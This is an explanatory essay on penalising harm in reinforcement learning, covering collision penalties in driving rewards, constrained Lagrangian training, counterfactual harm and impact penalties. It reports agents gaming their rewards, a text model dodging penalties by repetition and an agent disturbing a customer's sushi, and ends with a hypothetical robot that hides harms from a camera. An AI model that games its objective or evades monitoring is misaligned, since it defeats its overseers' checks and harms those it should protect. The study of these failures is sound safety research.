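One of the rewards, for a car crossing an intersection, subtracts 0.01 points per step, adds 1 for getting across and subtracts 10 for a collision. Knox and colleagues estimate that a successful crossing is worth 0.8 points, a crash −10.1, and waiting until time runs out −1. The equation gives s = 0.835, or about five successful crossings for each crash. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so the car breaks even at one collision every 110 metres, and a car that crashed every 200 metres would score higher than a parked one.

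Knox and colleagues examined ten papers in detail, and nine gave enough information for the calculation. Seven of the nine rewards gave a higher score to a drive that was sure to end in a crash halfway than to staying parked. One of the seven came from a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be held to real-world safety standards. Only the intersection reward and one other passed this first test, and under the latter, driving and staying parked scored equally at one collision every 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues also roughly estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 to 17. Even under the stricter of the two rewards, a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as those drivers would score better by driving than by staying parked.

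By the same arithmetic, the intersection reward would need a collision penalty of around 180,000, instead of 10, to require driving as safe as that drunk teenager's. This is a rough extrapolation because the path lengths, speeds and driving times are partly assumed, but errors in them are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

Three of the nine rewards used the same collision penalty of 10, so they are a useful test of whether a penalty carries over between tasks. The last column below gives the penalty at which a guaranteed crash halfway scores the same as staying parked, which I calculated by subtracting Knox and colleagues' totals.

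| Task | Half a drive, before the collision penalty | Staying parked | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing an intersection | −0.1 | −1 | 0.9 |
| Driving through a roundabout | 611.5 | −50 | 661.5 |
| Highway driving | 683.9 | 0 | 683.9 |

A penalty of 10 is more than enough to stop a guaranteed crash at the intersection, but it has almost no effect on the roundabout and highway, where a crash is no less serious. This is because the car receives a reward for its speed many times a second on those two roads, but at the intersection it receives a reward only once, at the end.

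A low penalty may have helped these researchers train their cars, since a car penalized heavily for every crash early in training may learn not to move. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty but argue that the final reward should still reflect the risk people would tolerate.

### Later driving rewards

Knox and colleagues analysed rewards from 2017 to 2020, so their numbers describe that period, not today's cars. Researchers have since changed the form of the collision penalty, but they still have to choose its size. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the basic collision penalty as a number set by hand. Some designers make it grow with the damage or the car's speed. According to the review, a drawback of these penalties is that they treat a near miss the same as a safe drive.

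*Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) addresses that objection by adding a penalty for risk, based on how close other vehicles are and how they are moving. The car then loses reward for creating danger even when it doesn't crash, so it no longer has to learn caution entirely from rare collisions. But the designer also has to balance the risk penalty against the task reward.

Sisask et al. (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, do not settle on one value. Their simulated cars earn 0.25 points for each waypoint, and a collision with another vehicle costs

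C·(1 + 0.1·speed)

where speed is in metres per second. The program draws C at random between 0 and 1 and gives it to the car as an input. At 10 metres per second, a collision costs the most careful cars 2 points, as much as eight waypoints, while a car with C = 0.1 loses less than one waypoint's worth. If C is at least 0.5, the collision also ends the drive, and the car loses every waypoint it might still have reached. A car with C = 0.49 can carry on earning, so the true cost of a crash jumps at 0.5 even though the stated penalty barely changes.

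Sisask et al. randomise C to fill the simulation with different kinds of drivers. The same technique could let a designer adjust a trained car's caution without retraining it, at least within the range of values used in training. Someone would still need to choose a value for real roads.

### Why a penalty seldom transfers unchanged

To deter harm completely, the penalty c must exceed the highest value of G/p in any state the agent can reach. G depends on the scale of the task reward, the discount factor, any time limit, and what the agent could earn without doing harm, while p depends on the sensors and the room. Moving a cleaning robot from a flat to a hotel could change all of these, even if the cat it must not harm is the same.

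Where some risk is unavoidable, the designer has to decide how much is acceptable, and a penalty copied from another task reflects someone else's decision. Often nobody made that decision deliberately. Eight of the driving papers' authors told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the car drove satisfactorily. Knox and colleagues warn that this can fit the reward to one test setting, with unknown effects elsewhere. Others can't easily check the result, because only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode.

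Knox and colleagues suggest expressing the whole reward in money. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, a figure it uses to weigh small reductions in the risk of death against their cost. If a car's task reward were also in dollars, designers could use the same penalty for a death on any road, though the car might still cause harm when the reward for doing so exceeded the penalty. Designers would also have to adjust for undetected harms. If the sensors caught only half of all deaths, the penalty for each detected death would have to be $23.2 million to average $11.6 million per death.

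## What goes wrong when an agent is trained with the penalty?

A break-even calculation compares finished policies and leaves out how the agent learns them. An untrained agent causes harm far more often than a trained one, so the same penalty reduces its total reward much more.

Suppose a delivery robot earns 50 points for each delivery and loses 100 for each person it hits. Once trained, a robot that always delivers and hits someone once in 1,000 trips averages 49.9 points a trip. Early in training, the robot might complete only one trip in 20 and hit someone on one trip in five, which averages 2.5 − 20 = −17.5. Staying in the depot earns 0. The robot may therefore learn to stay in the depot long before it is good enough to average more than 0 by delivering, and once it stays there it gets almost no practice.

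### Too small or too large

In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle, part of which lay outside a safe area. In one set of runs, the robot lost a fixed amount of reward whenever it left the area or was likely to leave it soon. With a penalty coefficient of 1, it pursued the reward despite very frequent penalties. With a coefficient of 5, it incurred few penalties but never learned to earn any reward. Any workable coefficient would have been between 1 and 5.

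The same penalty can also be too large for one robot and too small for another. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) penalized six simulated robots for the torque in their motors, to keep average torque below 25% and so reduce wear. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, the reward of a running robot called HalfCheetah fell from 2,989.5 to −0.4. The same coefficient barely reduced a humanoid robot's torque, from 28.6% to 28.5%.

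Raising the humanoid's penalty coefficient to 100 increased its torque to 30.5% and reduced its reward from 617.1 to 119.4. If the robot always found the best policy, a larger penalty on torque could never lead to more torque, so the learning algorithm must have failed to find it. Nobody could get hurt in either experiment, and torque and the unsafe area only stand in for harm, but the learning algorithm treats any penalized event the same way.

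### Rare, heavy penalties

Serious harms are usually rare, which makes their average penalty hard to estimate. Suppose the robot hits the cat on one step in 1,000 and loses 100 points each time, for an average penalty of 0.1 points per step. If a DQN learns from 32 past steps at a time, about 97% of its samples will contain no collision, and the robot's behaviour will look harmless in them. A sample with one collision gives an average penalty of 3.1 points per step, about 31 times the true figure.

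The network's estimates can therefore drift up for a long time and then drop suddenly. A penalty ten times as large makes each drop ten times as large, while the ordinary reward stays at 1 point a step. Learning more slowly would smooth the estimates, but the robot would need more experience, including more collisions.

*CSPO* (2026) similarly argues that methods that adjust the policy directly often need large penalty coefficients to keep the agent within its limits, and that large coefficients can make the updates noisier and the behaviour overly cautious. Experiments that isolate this effect are hard to find, so it is unclear how often it ruins training in practice.

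### Penalties that add up

Several modest penalties can do as much damage as one large one. Krishnan and Evans (2025) describe this problem in *RLNVR*, where they trained a small language model to write social media posts about news articles. Their penalties concerned the quality of the text, not harm to others, but the case is useful because they recorded how the model behaved under the penalties.

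The model earned a higher reward, typically between 0.1 and 0.8, the more its post resembled earlier posts that had done well. At each step, it wrote eight posts, and the training program compared their rewards. In the first run, the posts varied for about 80 steps. After step 100, all eight were identical, containing only the article's title and a link. They therefore earned identical rewards, so the program had no basis for changing the model.

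Krishnan and Evans added penalties for posts that were too alike. The model then began to repeat phrases within a post, so they penalized repetition as well. The full list was:

| Fault | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Echoing the prompt | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Posts too similar to each other | 0.1 |
| Repetition within a post | 0.15 to 0.2 |
| Other repetitive patterns | 0.2 |
| Empty response | 0.2 |

Even a post good enough to earn 0.8 would score below zero if it incurred every penalty. The model resorted to repeating its prompts, then its standing instructions, then any familiar phrases. Krishnan and Evans concluded that it had learned to avoid penalties rather than earn rewards, and they cut the penalties by 60–75%.

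They describe 0.85 inconsistently, as both the total penalty that overwhelmed the rewards and the maximum after a reduction from 2.8. The second account is more plausible, because the reduction would be 70% and most of the listed penalties also appear in their description of the training settings. But the listed penalties add up to between 0.85 and 1.0, so 0.85 is not the maximum either. The reduced total also breaks their own rule that stacked penalties should not exceed half of the typical positive reward (half of 0.8, or 0.4).

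Krishnan and Evans also reworded the model's instructions and left testing each change separately to future work, so it is hard to tell how much the smaller penalties helped. A long list of harms could still cause the same trouble for a robot, since a single clumsy move might frighten the cat, spill its water and scratch the floor.

Their rule would be risky for harm penalties, though. If the penalties could never total more than 0.4, a model that could gain 0.5 by harming someone would still do it.

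### Constrained training

The main remedy is constrained training, in which the designer chooses how much harm to allow and the training program works out the penalty. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. The designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the program raises the fine until the car collides no more often than that.

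The most common version is the Lagrangian method, which repeats four steps:

1. The environment reports a cost separately from the task reward, such as 1 for each collision.
2. The agent trains for a while on the task reward minus λ times the cost. The multiplier λ does the job of c, but it can change.
3. The program measures the agent's average cost and compares it with a limit d, which the designer chose in advance.
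4. The program updates the multiplier by the rule λ ← max(0, λ + η·(cost − d)), where η sets how fast λ changes.

Suppose the robot may collide with the cat at most once in ten episodes, so d = 0.1. With η = 20, λ starting at 0, and invented collision rates, three updates might go as follows.

| Update | Collisions per episode | Calculation | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0 + 20·(0.60 − 0.10) | 10 |
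| 2 | 0.40 | 10 + 20·(0.40 − 0.10) | 16 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 16 + 20·(0.05 − 0.10) | 15 |

The penalty per collision, λ, rises while the robot collides more often than the limit allows and falls while it collides less often. It settles when the collision rate equals the limit, or at zero if the robot stays within the limit without any penalty. If a manager later doubles the task reward and training continues, collisions will become more frequent and λ will rise in response, whereas a fixed penalty would stay too small. Starting λ at zero also gives an untrained robot a chance to learn the task before the penalty for harm becomes large.

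However, the penalty weight λ reacts with a delay. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observe that the usual update oscillates and overshoots, so agents break the limit during training. This happens because λ accumulates past violations. It keeps rising while the cost is above d, even if the agent is improving quickly, and may end up much too high. In the example, it can then fall by at most 2 per update, because the collision rate cannot go below zero. Stooke and colleagues reduce the swings by adding a term for the current violation and another for how fast the cost is changing.

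*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (2025) makes the related criticism that multipliers adjust slowly after a violation, and proposes a penalty that takes effect before the agent reaches the limit. In 2017, Achiam and colleagues had taken a different approach with CPO, an algorithm that calculates a new multiplier from scratch at every update and chooses a policy change that should keep the cost within the limit.

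### Does an adjustable price work better?

Tessler and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons. They tested no torque penalty, fixed penalty coefficients of 0.00001, 0.1 and 100, and their own method, which adjusts the coefficient during training. Each cell below gives average torque, then reward. The third column shows the fixed penalty with the highest reward among those that met the 25% limit.

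| Robot | No penalty | Best fixed penalty within the limit | Adjusted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94.4 | 2.4%, 11.7 | 24%, 72.7 |
| Walker2d | 24.6%, 3,364.1 | 13.6%, 823.5 | 25.2%, 591.6 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,610.7 | 15.7%, 865.9 | 26%, 1,138.5 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617.1 | none | 24.3%, 606.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2,989.5 | 13.87%, −0.4 | 26.7%, 1,547.1 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313.1 | 16.6%, 1,012.2 | 15.2%, 1,031.5 |

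The adjusted penalty was clearly better for Swimmer and Humanoid, slightly better for Ant, and clearly better for HalfCheetah if a small breach of the limit is acceptable. Tessler and colleagues consider the Hopper result inconclusive and concede that a fixed penalty did better on Walker2d. The Walker2d agent met the limit with no penalty and earned more than five times as much reward as it did with the adjusted penalty, so the adjustment itself can go wrong.

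The fixed penalties were unlikely to work well in this test, because 0.1 is 10,000 times as large as 0.00001. A value in between might have worked well for HalfCheetah, but finding it would have taken more training runs, which the adjustable penalty is meant to avoid.

Safety Gym, the benchmark that OpenAI's post announced, did not settle the question either. It contains 18 simulated environments in which a robot must reach goals, press buttons or push boxes without entering dangerous areas. In some, the robot must also avoid moving objects, fragile vases or pillars. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) trained two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, on the task reward alone. They also trained CPO and Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO with a limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode.

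Averaged over the 18 environments, the Lagrangian version of PPO removed about 97% of the plain version's excess over the limit but earned only 24% as much reward. CPO kept 78% of the reward but removed only 41% of the excess, which contradicted the earlier finding that it enforced limits better than multipliers did. In the environments with a four-legged robot, the Lagrangian version of PPO earned essentially nothing. A robot that barely moves satisfies a limit on harm, so constrained training can also produce a safe but useless agent.

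Ray and colleagues did not train any agent with a fixed penalty. Their benchmark therefore compares constrained training with training that has no protection, and they rely on earlier work, including the circle experiment, for their case against fixed penalties. They argue that a designer cannot tell before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. The multi-agent tests in *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) also lack a fixed-penalty baseline. In one task, where several agents jointly control a running robot, adding a multiplier cut the cost from 975.5 to 0.3 and the reward from about 5,058 to 1,751.

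*ROSARL* (2023) provides some evidence in favor of penalties. It replaces the agent's reward with a penalty on every unsafe step and sets no limit on the number of such steps. In one Safety Gym environment, this agent explored more safely than CPO and the Lagrangian version of TRPO, but it had difficulty earning reward while avoiding the unsafe areas. The comparison was uneven because the two constrained methods were allowed 25 unsafe steps per episode and were not rewarded for having fewer.

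### The case for limits

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue more broadly in *Position* that fixed penalties are the wrong default whenever a requirement is non-negotiable. Their experiments involve classification and shrinking neural networks, not reinforcement learning, but choosing a penalty poses much the same difficulty.

Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier that had to give a certain class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty coefficients spread over six orders of magnitude, and none came within one percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 numbers as values of η in the Lagrangian method, 15 worked. The constrained classifier was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the penalized one that came closest to the target. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable penalty coefficient between 1 and 2.15.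 In another experiment, finding a penalty that made a network small enough took seven full training runs, while a constrained method can do it in one. Each constrained run took at most about 5% longer than a penalized run.

More tuning does not always help, because sometimes no fixed penalty produces the behaviour the designer wants. Ramirez and colleagues prove this with a one-variable example in which every penalty leads to one of two extremes. The same can happen to a robot. Suppose it can work fast, which earns 100 points a day and causes 10 harms, work carefully, which earns 15 points and causes 2 harms, or stay put, which earns nothing and causes no harm. Working fast is best when the penalty per harm, c, is below 10, and staying put is best when c is above 10. Working carefully is never best, so a designer who gradually raised c would see the robot switch directly from working fast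 to staying put.

A limit of 2 harms a day rules out working fast and makes the careful policy the best of the three. If the limit applies only to the average, however, the robot can work fast one day in five and stay put on the others. That averages 20 points and 2 harms a day, which beats working carefully. To prevent this, the designer has to limit the harm on each day. Ray and colleagues mention several stricter limits, including one on the probability that the total harm exceeds some amount.

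Ramirez and colleagues also think limits make developers more accountable. Anyone can check whether a system meets a stated limit, and raising the limit is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty also relaxes the requirement, but it can look like routine tuning. They accept that penalties suit softer preferences, which have no clear line between acceptable and unacceptable results.

### The choice of limit, and harm during training

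With constrained training, the designer doesn't have to decide how heavily to penalise harm relative to reward, but still has to define the cost function, and the program can enforce a limit only on the events that function counts. Ray and colleagues discuss the criticism that this merely moves the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost function. They reply that a program can learn a cost function from human data, just as it can learn a reward function.

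The designer also has to choose d. A limit is easier to discuss than a penalty, because "one collision in ten episodes" means the same thing whatever the task's reward. But setting the limit to zero, the obvious choice for serious harm, can make training fail. *Safety Gym* experiments commonly use a limit of 25. When *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) set it to 0, the Lagrangian methods could not earn a reasonable reward, which the paper attributes to unstable training. One reason may be that cost − d can never be negative when d is 0, so the update rule can raise λ but never lower it. A few early accidents can then leave the penalty for harm permanently high.

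Even with a workable limit, the agent may do a lot of harm before it learns to respect it. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019), in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, warn that the Lagrangian method may be unsuitable when safety matters during training, because the current λ may be too low to make the policy safe. Achiam and colleagues saw this in the circle task. The robot trained with a multiplier stayed roughly within its limit until about the 350th round of training, when it learned to run. Its measured harm then rose sharply, before the multiplier could increase enough to restrain it.

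They also found that starting the multiplier at 1,000 in simpler environments kept the agents within the limit but could substantially reduce their reward, the same problem an oversized penalty causes.

In Safety Gym, the Lagrangian version of PPO had about a quarter as many unsafe steps over training as plain PPO. Most of the robots trained for 10 million steps, so even one that stayed exactly at the limit throughout would have had 250,000 unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues note that standard algorithms that learn only from fresh experience have to keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them. These events do no damage in a simulator, but if each update in the cat example followed 100 episodes in a real home, the robot would have hit the cat 100 times before its collision rate first fell below the limit.

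## What does a penalty leave out?

Suppose the designer of a household robot has found the right penalty for every harm on the list, so the robot never runs into the cat, however much reward it would gain. The robot may still shut the cat in a cupboard, because that harm isn't on the list. It may leave the front door open, and the cat may wander into the road an hour later, when the training episode is over and c can no longer be subtracted from the reward. It may put a heavy box in front of the cat flap, which hurts nobody at the time but stops the cat from going out. Or the cat may fall into a full bath while the robot keeps cleaning nearby.

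A designer can add any of these to the list, but only after thinking of it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, say that designers usually work this way, adjusting the reward by hand until the unwanted behaviour stops. They point out that this can't prevent side effects that nobody foresaw or observed. Failing to help is also awkward to list as an event, because that requires a rule for when the robot should have acted. Balogh's list had such a rule, but it covered the agent's own job of serving water on time, and rescuing cats isn't part of a cleaning robot's job.

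Researchers have tried to avoid listing harms by asking whether a person would have been better off if the agent had acted differently, or by penalizing the agent for any change to its surroundings.

### Would the person have been better off?

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a hypothetical disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, so a medical agent that receives a penalty of c for each death would expect a penalty of 0.2·c per patient either way. But treatment 1 kills nobody, while half of the people who die from treatment 2, or 10% of all patients, would have lived without it.

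To capture the difference, Richens and colleagues compare what happened to the person with what would have happened under a default action:

harm = average of max(0, value to the person under the default − value under the action taken)

Benefit is the same with the two values swapped. If survival is worth 1, death is worth 0 and the default is no treatment, the figures are:

| | Patients who survive | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
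|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0.3 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Benefit minus harm always equals the change in expected value, which is 0.3 for both treatments. An agent that maximises survival is therefore indifferent between them. Richens and colleagues subtract harm, weighted by k, from the person's utility. The agent then prefers treatment 1 for any k above zero.

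Penalizing bad outcomes regardless of their cause can also make an agent destructive. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects an average return of $100, give or take $100. Her AI assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it and return her $80, or make a trade that adds $10 to whatever she would have earned. An assistant penalized for variance never makes the trade, no matter how large the penalty, and if the penalty is large enough, it cancels the investment. Its objective treats swings in the market the same as swings the assistant caused. An assistant penalized only for counterfactual harm never lowers Alice's expected return. Similarly, a robot that loses points whenever the cat gets hurt, whoever hurts it, has a reason to keep the cat locked up.

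The choice of default determines whether failing to help counts as harm. If the default is to do nothing, inaction is harmless by definition, so the robot isn't penalized for ignoring the cat in the bath. If the default is treatment 1, a doctor who withholds it causes an expected harm of 0.3, because half of the patients die without treatment and treatment 1 would cure 60% of those. Richens and colleagues suggest using a placebo as the default when judging a drug, and standard clinical practice when judging a negligent doctor. The designer no longer has to list every harm, but does have to decide what the agent owes other people, which can't be determined from data.

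### A theorem about changed environments

Richens and colleagues also prove that no fixed score for outcomes can fully replace this comparison. They call an action strictly harmful if some other action would give the person at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. Treatment 2 is strictly harmful because treatment 1 is available.

Take any objective that scores only the action, its context and its outcome. According to the theorem, the environment can change in such a way that a strictly harmful policy maximises that objective, even if the agent retrains fully in the new environment. Utility minus k·harm, with k above zero, never has this defect in any environment. The result depends on several assumptions:

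- A single agent makes a single decision.
- No hidden factor influences both the agent's action and the outcome.
- The outcome matters enough to the person. For the default and at least two other actions, the best outcome of any one is better than the worst outcome of any other. A patient who would rather die treated than live untreated would break this condition.
- The environment changes only in how outcomes follow from actions.

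An agent that uses the counterfactual measure also needs a causal model of its environment, or at least bounds on the harm. Either would be hard for a robot to obtain in a house it has just entered.

The theorem shows that a bad change exists, but not that it is likely. Richens and colleagues give one example, using a model of how patients respond to different doses of the drug aripiprazole. In the original model, a dose slightly below the most effective one reduces harm by 90% and effectiveness by only 2%. An objective that penalizes variance also favours these gentler doses, so it looks safe. They then change the model so that untreated patients' symptoms vary widely and higher doses reduce that variation. An agent with the same objective then picks a dose that is less effective and more harmful than the one it would pick if it considered effectiveness alone.

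The theorem covers an ordinary harm penalty, since the penalty scores observable events. But it also covers the person's own utility. A companion theorem shows that even an agent that cares only about the person's welfare, and knows exactly what they value, will be strictly harmful after some change. Learned concern usually aims for something less accurate. The theorems therefore support counterfactual reasoning, but they give no reason to prefer learned concern to a penalty.

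### Estimating harm from patient records

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend the comparison to a series of decisions. At each step, the agent receives

utility = outcome − k·(harm rate)

The harm rate is the probability that a person in the current state would do worse under the chosen action than under a reference action, such as the mildest treatment. The designer can also use a reference policy, such as current medical practice, so that the reference action depends on the state.

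In their example, four patients can have surgery or medication at each of two steps. Surgery at both steps gives the highest total outcome, 30, but half of the operations leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Using medication at the second step lowers the total to 29 and halves the average harm rate to a quarter. Since the second round of surgery adds 1 point and harms two people, the weight k has a break-even value of 0.5, above which the agent will switch to medication, just as c has a break-even value.

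The hard part is estimating the harm rate, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without surgery. Li and colleagues assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the result. They also have to assume a correlation, ρ, between how well a person would do under one treatment and under the other. If outcomes follow a bell curve,

harm rate = Φ((mean under reference − mean under action) / σ)

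where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two outcomes. Suppose surgery averages 6 and medication averages 5, each with a standard deviation of 1. With ρ = 0, surgery harms 24% of patients. With ρ = 0.9, it harms about 1%. The records would look the same in both cases, so Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values for ρ.

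They tested the method on 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, each with 60 months of records, and four combinations of drugs. With ρ = 0, the estimated results were:

| Policy | Outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past treatment in the records | 3.345 | 0.383 |
| Trained on outcome alone | 6.063 | 0.268 |
| Trained with k = 3 | 5.324 | 0.122 |
| Trained with k = 5 | 5.112 | 0.081 |
| Trained with k = 7 | 5.095 | 0.065 |

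The harm-aware policies reduced the harm rate by 54% to 76%. Their outcomes were 12% to 16% lower than those of the policy trained on outcome alone, though Li and colleagues call the two comparable. Li and colleagues also report a harm rate of 0.268 for the outcome-only policy at every value of ρ. By their formula, the estimate should change with ρ, so they may have scored that policy with a single assumed correlation.

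The study compared the harm-aware policies with one that ignores harm, with past treatment and with random choices. It did not test a penalty for listed events or any form of learned concern. Its definition of harm covers only the immediate outcome of each decision. If a drug helped this month but damaged the liver next year, it would worsen the patient's later outcomes, but the damage would not count towards the harm rate.

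Hospital records already measure the patient's health because improving it is also the task. A cleaning robot's records contain nothing about the cat's welfare, so the designer would first need a way to measure it to use this method at home, and learned concern tries to estimate that welfare.

### Penalizing every unnecessary change

Impact penalties avoid the question of welfare. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the general form as

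reward = task reward − k·(deviation of the current state from a reference state)

where k is now the weight on impact. The idea is that the penalty should outweigh the small gain from walking through a vase instead of around it, but not the large gain from making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs.

A simple measure of deviation is how hard it would be to return to the reference state. This treats all irreversible changes alike, so once the agent has broken one vase, it gets no further penalty for breaking a hundred. The measure also fails in the box gridworld of Leike and colleagues, where even the careful route leaves the agent on the other side of the box, unable to restore the original arrangement.

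Relative reachability fixes this by comparing how easily the agent can reach each state it might want to reach now with how easily it could have from the reference state, then averaging the losses. Suppose there are 100 possible states and distance doesn't matter. If pushing the box sideways puts 5 of them out of reach and pushing it into the corner puts 60 out of reach, the penalties are 0.05·k and 0.6·k, so the agent has a reason to push it sideways.

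Attainable utility preservation replaces the list of states with a set of other goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, have the agent learn Q-values for several extra reward functions as well as its own. It never acts to earn these extra rewards. They serve only to measure how much an action changes what the agent could achieve:

penalty = k·(sum of |Q(action) − Q(doing nothing)| over the extra rewards) / (sum of Q(doing nothing))

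Turner and colleagues generated the extra rewards at random. In one of their gridworlds, a person paces across the agent's route, and the agent removes the person by bumping into them. No reward function is designed to penalize this, but removing the person changes which states the agent can reach, and therefore its Q-values for many of the extra rewards. They normally used 30 extra rewards but found that five were enough to discourage side effects. They take this as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal tends to go with the ability to achieve others.

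The weight k still matters. Reaching the goal ended the episode and any chance of earning the extra rewards, so finishing the task was worth 1 − k. With k above 1, the agent never finished. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high k and lowering it until the agent does something useful. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents a way to adjust k automatically during use, with guarantees on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. But this method needs some way to recognise an undesirable outcome, which brings back part of the problem with the list.

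Impact penalties also measure the agent's options rather than the cat's. A robot that shuts the cat in a cupboard can easily open the door, so it loses almost none of its own options. Frightening the cat may not change the robot's options. Blocking the cat flap with a box counts only to the extent that it limits what the robot can do. A designer could instead base the reward on others' future value.

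### Taking the sushi away

An impact penalty can give an agent a reason to interfere with people who have nothing to do with its task. Krakovna and colleagues show this with an example set in a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. A dish moves along the belt towards a customer, who will eat it when it arrives. The agent's task is to reach a goal elsewhere in the room.

If the penalty measures deviation from the starting state, in which the sushi is uneaten, it counts the customer eating the sushi as a deviation. The agent can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt. An agent with no impact penalty leaves the customer alone.

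The method in the 2020 paper, which rewards the agent for staying able to do possible future tasks, has the same problem in its basic form. Suppose two future tasks are equally likely, one requiring the sushi to be whole and the other requiring it to have been eaten. A task is worth 1 if its goal already holds and 0.99 if the agent could achieve it in one step. If the customer eats the sushi, the tasks are worth 0 and 1. If the agent takes the dish, they are worth 1 and 0.99, since the agent could still let the customer eat the sushi.

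Krakovna and colleagues remove the incentive with a baseline policy, which is what the agent would do by default, usually nothing. Their method compares the real agent with a hypothetical one that has followed this policy from the start. The real agent gets credit for a future task only when both agents could have completed it, so in a deterministic environment, the credit for each task is the lower of the two agents' values for that task.

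| | Customer eats | Agent takes the dish |
|---|---|---|
| Average value, no baseline policy | 0.5 | 0.995 |
| Average value, baseline of doing nothing | 0.5 | 0.495 |

The customer would have eaten the sushi by default, so the agent no longer gets credit for keeping it whole. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in any deterministic environment, no policy can earn more of this extra reward than the baseline policy. The agent therefore has no reason to depart from the baseline except to do its task.

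In the experiments, the agent without a baseline policy interfered with the sushi in every episode, and the agent with one never did. When a neural network estimated the values, the two agents interfered an average of 0.64 and 0.05 times per episode, respectively. The method also prevented side effects in small gridworlds with vases and boxes. In the largest gridworld, the version with a neural network still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent trained on the task alone. The experiments did not include a harm penalty or learned concern.

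The proof does not extend to environments with random events. Suppose a visitor walks into the room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not interfere when the visitor is about to knock it over, and should not break the vase itself the other 90% of the time. To do both, the agent has to know what would have happened on this occasion, not just the average over both cases. A simulator can replay the same random events with a different action, but Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to do this outside a simulator. Li and colleagues face a similar difficulty because a patient can't take both treatments.

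### Harm that comes later

The reference state also affects whether the penalty covers delayed harm. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues favoured a stepwise reference, which is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing on its latest step. This avoids a problem that arises when the reference is a world in which the agent never acted. In that case, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt has an incentive to collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken without the agent.

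If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is already falling by the next step, and doing nothing won't save it. The stepwise penalty then treats the breakage as the default outcome, so it doesn't penalize the agent for it. Krakovna et al. and Turner et al. both address this by simulating what would follow if the agent did nothing from that point on, with and without its latest action, and comparing the results.

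The 2020 paper shows that this is still not enough. In its example, an agent has to open its front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house. The stepwise method penalizes the agent for opening the door, since the simulation predicts the broken vase. Once the door is open, though, the broken vase becomes the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore now recommend comparing the agent with one that has done nothing since the start, so that closing the door avoids a penalty. To stop the agent putting the rescued vase back on the belt, they suggest rewarding it for as long as the vase is intact, instead of once for picking it up.

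With any of these references, the agent receives no penalty for doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues accept that the default may turn out badly, but they don't count the results as the agent's side effects. The robot could let the cat drown without penalty, and a penalty for every change could even discourage it from rescuing the cat.

### Avoiding harm or avoiding the penalty

Even a complete list of harms does not guarantee that the agent will learn to avoid them, because the penalty applies only to harms that are detected. Suppose the robot gains 30 points by injuring the cat, the penalty is 100 points, and a camera detects 90% of injuries. The average penalty is then 90 points per injury, so the robot avoids injuring the cat. Now suppose it can give up 2 points to steer the cat behind the sofa first, where the camera detects only 10% of injuries. The average penalty falls to 10 points,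 and the robot gains 18 points on average. The robot can learn this by trial and error, without understanding cameras, because injuries behind the sofa are penalized less often.

A penalty of 300 would outweigh the reward for the trip behind the sofa, but if the camera detected nothing there, no penalty would be large enough. Constrained training could make matters worse, because the program would record fewer injuries and so reduce the penalty.

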